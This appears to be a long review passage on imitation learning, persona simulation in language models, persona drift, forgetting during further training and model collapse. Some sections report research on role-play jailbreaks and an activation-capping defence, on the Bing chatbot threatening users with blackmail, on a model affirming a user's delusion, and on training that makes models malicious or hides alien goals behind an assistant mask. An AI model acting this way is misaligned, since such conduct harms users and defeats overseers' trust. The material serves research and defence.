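The table compares four common responses to these failures. "More recordings" means adding recordings of the same kind, and "own runs" means training on what happened when the imitator acted.

| Failure | More recordings | Larger model | Own runs with feedback from the world | Demonstrator's labels on the imitator's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion, including copycat behavior | Sometimes, but often slowly | Not reliably | Yes, if the runs have a score | Often |
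| Hidden fact that the imitator can never infer | No | No | Can improve results, but cannot make the imitator act as the demonstrator would | No |
| Self-delusion | No | Only if the model can then infer the fact from its inputs | Yes | Yes, if the demonstrator knows the fact |
| Predictor-policy incoherence | No | No | Yes, with repeated retraining on successful runs | Only if the labels come from a good player |

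More recordings can reduce causal confusion because some of them make it possible to tell the cause from whatever usually occurs with it. In the traffic light example, only the moment when the light turns green is informative. A thousand hours of driving contain many such moments, but they are still a tiny part of the data and of the training loss.

A larger model may know who wrote the paper and so not need to guess. When it still does not know a fact, greater accuracy does not prevent the false inference, because that inference follows from a correct model of the demonstrator.

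Recordings also cannot replace the imitator's own runs when the demonstrator acted on a fact hidden from the imitator. Suppose the trader bought in one recording, but the imitator practicing on it chooses to sell. The recording does not show what the trader would have done after selling. Switching to a recording that begins with a sale does not help, because the trader probably sold there because the price was about to fall. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of actions and results. Learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about what the demonstrator knew, and in 2021 they considered it an open problem how to build these assumptions into the training of large sequence models.

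## Language models as simulators of characters

The demonstrator behind a language model is the whole crowd of people who wrote its training text. A developer usually wants one steady character from it, such as a helpful assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how such a character arises and why it can change. Their account covers base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, and it rests on three premises:

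1. The model predicts how a given text continues.
2. How a text continues depends on who is speaking, so a good prediction has to fit the speaker that the text implies.
3. The text so far rarely settles who is speaking. The best prediction is therefore an average over all the characters who fit it, with more weight on the more probable ones.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the third premise as a formula. Let z stand for a possible speaker, including that speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. Then

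p(next words | text) = Σ (over all z) p(z | text) · p(next words | text, z)

Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. They compare a conversation to improvised theater, in which a character takes shape during the performance. Their claim is only about behavior, and they take no position on whether a model stores the characters internally.

The game of twenty questions is a simple test. A person asks a model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. The model never settled on an object at the start, and the theory holds that it never settles on a character either. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden written record of the object would solve the problem, and the reasoning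 that many current models write before answering could serve as one.

### What one odd sentence does

Suppose an adviser in a conversation can only be a sober adviser, who flatters the user in 1% of sentences, or a flatterer, who does so in 50%. The opening of the conversation makes the sober adviser 99% probable. By Bayes' rule, each flattering sentence multiplies the odds that the adviser is the flatterer by 0.5/0.01 = 50. Each plain sentence multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.99, which roughly halves them.

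| The adviser's sentences so far | Weight on the flatterer | Chance that the next sentence flatters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.5% |
| One flattering | 34% | 17% |
| Two flattering | 96% | 48% |
| One flattering, then five plain | 1.6% | 1.8% |

A single odd sentence makes another one over ten times as likely, and it takes about six plain sentences to undo this effect. The effect is the same whether a person wrote the odd sentence or the model sampled it at random. This is the same inference as in self-delusion, but here it doesn't make predictions worse, because no fact outside the text determines which adviser is speaking. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found may work in a similar way.

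### Why a perfect predictor can drift

If the model writes every sentence itself, flattery does not become more common on average. The weight on the flatterer jumps in a few conversations and shrinks in the rest, and these changes cancel exactly. In the long run, about one conversation in 100 settles on the flatterer and the rest on the sober adviser.

A steady drift needs another cause. It can arise because the user writes things the model would hardly ever have produced, or because people in real texts change. Suppose sober advisers in the training text have a 0.1% chance per sentence of turning into flatterers, and never turn back. A perfect predictor reproduces this, so 63% of its sober advisers have become flatterers after 1,000 sentences. It has still copied the writers faithfully, with zero distance between its runs and theirs, but the developer wanted an adviser that stays sober.

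A base model's character therefore depends entirely on the text. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a developer's description of the character at the start of a conversation is necessarily brief, and the conversation then extends or overwrites it. They apply this to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. Stories of rejected lovers are common in the training text, so a conversation that starts to resemble one is likely to continue as one.

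Drift can also happen because the model predicts badly. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They proposed that the opening instructions influence the next word less and less as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). A careful reader would still remember those instructions, so a model that loses track of them is making a prediction error.

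### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked with activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each token:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or bard, and collected 1,200 answers per role to questions that different characters would answer differently.
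2. Another language model checked which answers really played the role, and they dropped the rest.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its usual self.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the usual self. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.

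A separate analysis of how the roles differ found nearly the same direction, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. When the researchers pushed base models toward the assistant end, the models' completions of the phrase "My job is to" more often described supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant. This supports the idea that later training builds the assistant largely out of characters the model had already learned from text.

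The researchers then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. The three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. They moved most when users revealed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on themselves, or asked for a particular literary voice.

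The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the earlier position. So the context controls the character, as the theory predicts, but the character persists less from one answer to the next than the adviser in the example. The measurement may also partly reflect the topic, since answers about grief and code differ whoever gives them.

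Distance from the assistant end makes harmful behavior possible but not certain. The researchers had Qwen play a role in one turn and then asked it a harmful question in the next. The farther its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Qwen complied more often when playing demons than when playing angels, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

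To limit drift, Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly while the model was writing. With h for the activation at some layer of the network, v for the axis and τ for a chosen minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies toward the assistant end. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to h to bring it up to τ. Otherwise, the rule leaves h unchanged. The best setting applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the assistant's average position.

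They tested this on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) that assign the model a harmful role. Without the limit, these worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, though by those figures at least a quarter of the attempts still worked.

The limit also changed how several long conversations went. In one, a user became convinced that they had awakened a conscious AI and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the limit, Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, but with it, Qwen answered the same messages cautiously. Ordinary questions can have a similar effect. After a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a dealer in inside information, a series of requests for plain explanations moved it back toward the assistant end, and it refused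 the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In the two-character example, plain sentences restore the sober adviser in the same way.

These three models are small by current standards, and none of them used written reasoning. The users were also simulated, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is with real people.

### Sessions of thousands of steps

Real working sessions last much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied one programming session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. A fresh assistant typically replies that it has no preferences, whereas one that has been through the session might pick Python. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant's. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions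 after meaningless filler of the same length.

The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. The researchers then repeated the test with 57 sessions, mostly on a single model. The shift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and became slightly smaller afterward. Coding tools often replace a long history with a summary, but across 169 such replacements, the shift changed by only 0.03 points on average. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original, so the shift seems to come from the kind of text rather than its length or particular story.

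An early shift that then stays level is consistent with the two-character example, where two sentences were enough to determine the character, but not with a character that is gradually lost. A simpler possible explanation is that informal working text leads to informal answers.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The average across the 57 sessions was 0.165 points, and scores from five different models differed even on the direction of the effect. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models and found a shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a session that a Claude model had written, so the test does not measure how much they would have shifted in sessions they wrote themselves.

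Inserting one short reminder brought nearly all models back to the usual answers. This is weak evidence that the reminder restored a character, because it states outright that an AI assistant has no aesthetic preferences. An unrelated exchange with the same structure worked as well as the reminder at keeping models to a required output format.

### Simulating particular people

If a prompt selects a character, a long enough prompt about one person might select that person. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered surveys in their place. People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people give the same answer two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents built from such interviews scored 0.83 on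 this scale for a large social survey, and 0.86 when also given other survey answers. Agents given only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so two hours of interview added fairly little. In economic games, the score was 0.66.

High accuracy is possible without much knowledge of the individual. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80% of the time. A correlation across people is a stricter measure because it counts only the differences between them. For a panel of 2,058 Americans who answered about 500 questions each, *Synthetic Personalities* gives an accuracy of 0.88 on the same scale. Peng and colleagues used data from this panel to build simulated individuals and tested them in 19 studies. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real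 person's answers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that these simulations were no more accurate than ones based on demographic facts alone and differed from one another less than people do.

Conversation gives a similar result. The *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Five strangers picked the simulated replies as more plausible at least as often as the real ones, but seven acquaintances preferred the real ones, evidently because they recognized things that made no difference to the strangers.

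Wellyanto and colleagues used live conversations of up to ten minutes to test a system that drew on ten years of one author's messages. Each judge was a friend or colleague of that author and chatted with two hidden partners about a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In 20 rounds, the partners were the author and the system, and the judges correctly picked the author in 13. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend imitating the author, and the judges picked the system in seven. Both results are compatible with guessing. For the first, the true rate of recognition could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

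Simulated people seem to lose their individuality over days and weeks. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites evidence that simulated records of long-term online activity converge on an overly positive average person. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) compared 36 models on how people's states of mind change over time. The models captured the direction of a change better than its size or how much one person varies. These tests don't address the harder question of whether a simulated person could keep learning as the real one does.

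The mixture formula suggests one reason for this blandness. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits an enormous number of people. Given the same list twice, a model can generate different additional traits each time, in effect simulating two different people. To keep the model simulating one person, a researcher has to supply a long life story or put each new trait back into the text.

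### Does later training put the character in the weights?

Kang and colleagues give a second reason, which is also an objection to the theory. Researchers mostly simulate people with models further trained as assistants. This training rewards a single consistent voice, so the speaker's personality no longer depends much on the text, and the weights p(z | text) in the formula hardly change.

They tested this by comparing base models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. A good predictor of human text should assign about the same probability to real human replies as to its own, since both should come from the same distribution. The base models nearly did this, but the assistant versions assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to human ones, so they no longer predict people in general. However, base models sometimes write something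 out of place, and their replies may stop matching a person's intentions over a long conversation. Kang and colleagues got the best overall results by having a base model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose among them without editing.

A character that comes from training should be harder for the text to change. There is some evidence that models return to a default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work in which models gradually dropped the constraints that users had set and went back to their usual responses. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* proposes that models without a human partner converge on whatever character training reinforced most. The two-character example has no such return, since its starting weights never regain their influence once the text has outweighed them. Training can also target consistency directly. *PICon*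 (2026) mentions that Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over many turns to make assigned characters contradict themselves less.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, try to fit later training into the theory. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. An example in which the Assistant secretly writes insecure code makes malicious characters more probable, which would explain why such training can lead to malice in unrelated conversations. If the user in the example asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only of obedience, and the wider effect disappears.

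In the earlier example, this kind of training lowers the flatterer's starting weight, say from 1% to 0.01%. After two flattering sentences, the weight on the flatterer is 20% instead of 96%, but after three it is 93%. Making the flatterer 100 times less probable at the start delays the change by little more than one sentence. That would agree with the conclusion of Lu and colleagues that later training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. Training could protect the character better if it also changed how much an odd sentence shifts the weight between characters, so that flattery was no longer strong evidence of a flatterer.

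Marks and colleagues also report that the Assistant's preferences affected a prediction about a coin flip in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, which is hard to explain if the model is purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a probability problem, and tails meant that it would help to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favored the outcome with the task it preferred, while its base model mostly stayed near 50%.

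They describe several interpretations of such findings. At one extreme, the model has no goals and only runs the simulation, so any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users talking, even if none of the characters has that aim.

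Marks and colleagues do not claim to know which of these is right. Reinforcement learning can teach a network that has never seen a human game to pursue goals in chess and Go, so goals do not have to come from imitated characters. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make language models less like simulators, although they noticed no such change during 2025, when developers increased it substantially.

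## What further training does to a copied behavior

Compounding error and persona drift happen within a run, while the model's weights stay fixed, so a restarted robot or a new conversation begins with the same policy as before. Further training changes the weights, so its effects persist after a restart. Developers keep training their models to add skills and facts or to correct mistakes, and this often makes older behavior worse, an effect called forgetting.

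### Why new training damages old behavior

Suppose a policy steers by adding up two inputs, where c says how sharply the road curves and b says how steeply it is banked:

steering = w₁·c + w₂·b

The policy steers by w₁c + w₂b, where c is 1 on a curve and b is 1 on a banked road. In the old recordings every curve was banked and the correct steering was 1, and training set w₁ and w₂ to 0.5 each. The new recordings show curves on flat roads, where the correct steering is also 1 but the policy at first steers only 0.5. Further training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, because w₂ has no effect when b is 0. On banked curves, the car now steers 1.5, which is 50% too far.

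The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would work on both kinds of road. Training doesn't find them because the new data contains no banked curves, so the growing error on such curves never adds to the loss. Mixing one old example into the new data would be enough to lead training to these weights. This is called replay, and Pomerleau's changing set of 200 road scenes for ALVINN was an early form of it.

### Distance from the starting model

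Some training methods cause much more forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which copies recorded answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and a robot policy to pick up a can. They then tested older skills, using six general benchmarks for the language model and drawer tasks for the robot. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old scores almost unchanged while fine-tuning had lowered them, with the largest difference after training on mathematics.

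The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. So that they could repeat the training many times, they used a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model to the updated one on the new task's inputs, even though this measurement uses no old data. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71%.

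Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the updated model will give A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The divergence from the updated model to the starting one is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Cloning demonstrations that all use B also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

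Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one, assuming a right-or-wrong reward and a convex set of available policies. Neural networks generally do not satisfy the convexity condition. Two experiments support the link between divergence and forgetting more directly. The small network forgot even less under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. On the chemistry task, cloning the model's own correct answers, freshly generated at each step, worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old skills, and whether the relation holds for the largest models.

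### Limits of the KL relation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions raised its score on them by 11 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by 38 points on average. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 points without any such loss.

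However, the KL divergence predicted forgetting much less well here. Its correlation with forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. The table shows some results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| New task | Training | KL divergence from the starting model | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
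| General knowledge | Fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

A divergence of 35 did almost no harm on one task, while a divergence of 3 lowered performance by 14 points on another. Pooling such different tasks may partly explain the low correlation. A developer cannot expect one limit on divergence to protect old behavior on every task.

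The experiments confirm that on-policy data matters, but it has to be fairly fresh. As the table shows, answers that the model wrote before training began did not prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. In a simulation with simple bell curves, a policy trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new behavior was far from anything the starting policy did.

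Longer sequences of tasks show clearer losses. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones during its original training, which would make those skills look easier to retain. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured on each task right after training on it, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, a drop about twice as large.

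Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks. The steering example shows why, since w₂ could take any value without affecting the car on flat roads. They prove that

lost reward on an old task ≤ B · √(H·k/2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the length of an answer in tokens, and k is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the updated one, measured in situations the old policy reaches on the old task. As with the earlier limit for whole runs, the proof combines the chain rule with Pinsker's inequality.

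Their own method avoids storing old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. Final average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best other method they tried. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and imitation usually has only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to get on-policy training from demonstrations alone. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning, and it uses one model in two roles:

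1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt together with the demonstrator's answer as an example. It computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's, and the process continues with another prompt.

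This is teacher-to-student distillation in which the teacher's only advantage is a demonstration in its prompt. That advantage can be large. On the tool-use task, the starting model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the matching demonstration. With the demonstration, the model was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 nats after ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model that learned three skills in turn kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took about four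 times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters and seven points better on one with 14 billion.

The method can copy a demonstrator unfaithfully because the student learns the model's interpretation of a demonstration, which may differ from what the demonstrator would do. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" because the teacher had been given a text, although their own prompts contained none. The method also had trouble turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. It seems to preserve old habits partly by limiting how much a new demonstrator can change them.

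A close relative of the method caused a great deal of forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimization, in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. Accuracy in mathematics rose to 56.4%, but fell to 34.4% after three later tasks in science, tool use and programming. When the teacher was updated more quickly to follow the student, performance collapsed to almost zero after the third task. Training with GRPO raised mathematics accuracy to only 44.7% at first, but the final model scored above the starting model in every category.

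Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher that has seen the solution generally moves the student farther from the starting model than its success rate requires. Many different answers may be correct, but the teacher favors the wording and reasoning of the solution it saw. On-policy data determines where the student gets feedback, but that feedback can still move the student far from the starting model. The study did not test self-distillation fine-tuning itself, so it does not refute the earlier results, which also covered a shorter sequence of tasks.

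### Replaying the model's own answers

Ordinary replay keeps some recordings from earlier tasks and mixes them into the new training data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the old prompts but replace the recorded answers:

1. After each task, the current model answers a set of prompts from earlier tasks.
2. A program scores these answers and keeps the best ones.
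3. The answers it keeps join the data for the next task, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning continues.

The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters after eight tasks, with replayed examples amounting to 1% of the data.

| Method | Average points lost on earlier tasks | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without replay | 13.9 | 55.0% |
| Replay of recorded answers | 4.3 | 62.6% |
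| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 1.0 | 61.2% |
| On-policy replay | 2.3 | 65.5% |

Self-distillation forgot least, but its final accuracy was lower, mainly because it never learned to summarize meetings well. The version tested here was ordinary fine-tuning with an added KL penalty, so it may not behave exactly like the original method.

The benefit of on-policy replay depended on selecting good answers. When replay made up 10% of the data, the model lost 0.65 points with on-policy replay and 1.4 with ordinary replay. When the researchers replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best, the loss rose to 3.5 points. Selecting the answers in which the model was most confident, which doesn't require knowing the correct solutions, worked about as well overall. It did worse on some arithmetic problems, where the model was often confident in wrong answers.

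These scores all measure skill. On-policy replay trains the imitator on its own answers instead of the demonstrator's recorded ones, so the imitator's habits can gradually replace the demonstrator's while its scores stay high.

### Robots that learn one task after another

Robot policies forget in much the same way. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two large policies on simulated tasks in sequence. Without replay of old data, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average. When 20% of the old data was replayed, they lost almost nothing on most sets of tasks. With 2% replayed, they lost 10 to 20 points, while small policies without large-scale pretraining lost 40 to 50.

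Even when a large policy seemed to have lost a skill, a few steps of training on the old task restored it, so much of what the policy had learned was still in the weights. Repairing this forgetting therefore takes little training, but it requires noticing the problem and still having data for the old task.

High success on old tasks does not prove that a policy still follows its instructions. In *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on ten simulated tasks in turn, each with a written instruction. Final average success was 8% with plain fine-tuning, 59% with replay, and 81% with a method that adds new modules for new tasks. The last method showed no forgetting. The researchers then changed one part of an instruction, such as the object to move, so that it specified a different goal in the same scene. The best policy reached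 the new goal 31% of the time and the old goal 45%.

These policies may always have relied more on the scene than on the instructions. Raghavan and colleagues tested changed goals only after the last task, so their result cannot show whether the sequence of updates increased that reliance. Some of the new goals may also have been physically hard to reach. Still, on a test that used only the original instructions, this policy would have appeared to retain nearly everything it had learned.

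Replay can work without any of the original recordings. One method in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) runs the earlier policies in a simulator and replays their rollouts. This worked nearly as well as replaying real demonstrations, though the experiment covered only four additional tasks.

### Copies trained on copies

When each policy learns from the previous policy's rollouts, the original behavior can disappear over many generations even though each copy is accurate.

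Suppose the demonstrator produces random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. The first imitator sees 100 of them, calculates their mean and variance, and produces 100 new numbers from a bell curve with those values. The next imitator learns only from these new numbers, and so on. The variance of a sample around its own mean is on average slightly too small, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. For n numbers,

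average new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 generations 0.99^100 remains, or about 37%.

Most chains keep less variance than the average, which is pulled up by a few chains that happened to keep much more. In half of them, less than about 13% of the original variance remains. The center of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Even if the 1% bias were corrected, random errors would still compound, and half of the chains would end with less than about 36% of the original variance.

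Rare behavior disappears fastest. At the start, a number more than three standard deviations from the center comes up once in 370 draws. With 37% of the variance and the same center, a number that far out would come up about once in 1.4 million. An imitator could therefore lose its demonstrator's rare but important response to emergencies.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse and showed it in a small language model. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated. Later models predicted real text less well. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation,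 the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not usually discard their old data. They compared training each generation only on new data with training it on all the data collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error when data accumulates. Experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules showed the same contrast.

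In the bell curve example, the newest numbers make up only 1/k of the accumulated data in generation k, so the average loss of variance falls from 1/100 to 1/(100k²). Over any number of generations, these losses add up to less than 2%.

| What each new copy learns from | Average variance left after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the latest copy | 37% |
| 100 numbers from the latest copy and all earlier numbers | 98.4% |
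| 100 numbers from the latest copy and the 100 original ones | 98.7% |

Keeping the original data stops error from growing without limit, but it does not make generated data as good as new demonstrations. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample, as a developer with a limited budget might. Performance fell slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves for a regression problem that even a small share of generated data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows.

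On-policy replay scores the model's generated answers and keeps only those that pass a test. The test adds information from outside the model. This protects what the test measures, but it could speed up the loss of rare answers that score slightly lower.

### What to keep for checking an update

After an update, a developer can check fidelity only against something that the update has not changed.

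A developer can compare the imitator directly with the demonstrator by using old recordings held back from both training and replay. If the developer uses the same recordings before and after further training, any rise in the expected logarithmic loss equals the rise in KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator. But the developer can learn little from these recordings about a new mistake that leads the updated imitator to situations the demonstrator never reached.

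The old model can supply probabilities in those places too. A developer can run the old and new models on old prompts, let each model's actions determine what it sees next, and calculate the divergence between them in either direction. This measures how much the behavior has changed, but not which model is closer to the demonstrator. It also requires the old prompts or a simulator of the old tasks, because the models can agree on the new task and still differ on others.

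Total variation distances between successive versions can be added to bound the distance between the first and the last, but KL divergences cannot. If the first copy's runs are within 0.02 of the demonstrator's and an update changes them by at most 0.03, the updated copy's runs are within 0.05 of the demonstrator's. After ten updates of this size, the bound is 0.32. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve all ten updates without noticing the total change, so it is worth keeping the first copy for comparison as well as the latest.

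In situations the demonstrator never recorded, the old model's output is only a guess about what the demonstrator would do. When the old and new models' outputs differ there, only the demonstrator can settle which is right, and a demonstrator who has kept learning may no longer answer as they would have at the time of the recordings.

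## Whether an imitator can copy someone who is learning

An imitator learns from recordings that stop on some date, but the demonstrator goes on learning. A copy of a junior programmer might act as the programmer would for an hour but be a poor copy after a year, because the programmer has picked up new skills and the copy has not. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an online essay, defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving for as long as a system exists. Most current AI systems lack this ability. If someone explains a subject to a language model in one conversation, the model normally cannot access that explanation in the next.

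A demonstrator who is learning still has a policy if the "situation" includes everything that has happened to the demonstrator so far. The programmer's actions in December then depend partly on a bug from March. Foster and colleagues' theorem about long runs does not exclude such demonstrators, but it assumes that some policy available to the imitator matches the demonstrator's. It is unclear whether any available policy can match that of a demonstrator who learns for months.

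### The argument from fixed weights

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who trained as a physicist, argued that with current methods none can:

1. Someone who keeps learning changes internally over a very long series of steps, and later steps build on earlier ones. In a neural network, these are changes to the weights.
2. A trained imitator has fixed weights.
3. At any realistic size, the imitator's activations and written notes cannot stand in for those changes, except over a few steps.
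4. So no setting of the imitator's weights makes it act as the learner would over months, and training can only find the closest available substitute.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would find the learner's own rule, but argues in effect that realizability fails in practice because a transformer can't represent that rule. Byrnes expects language models to be good at imitating someone as they are today, or after a month of introductory category theory, but not someone who spends years building a field that no training text describes.

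One thought experiment behind this view uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its developers stop it at an Elo rating of 2500, the level of a human grandmaster. They train a transformer on the complete record of its progress so far, freeze the transformer, and let it continue the record. AlphaZero itself would reach about 3500 after millions more games, and a player at that level should score about 99.7% against one rated 2500.

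Byrnes is confident that the transformer would not keep improving. It could easily copy AlphaZero's play at 2500, but to improve further it would have to reproduce in its activations how AlphaZero improves. AlphaZero searches ahead on each move with thousands of calls to a network of about 30 million weights, and it adjusts those weights after each game.

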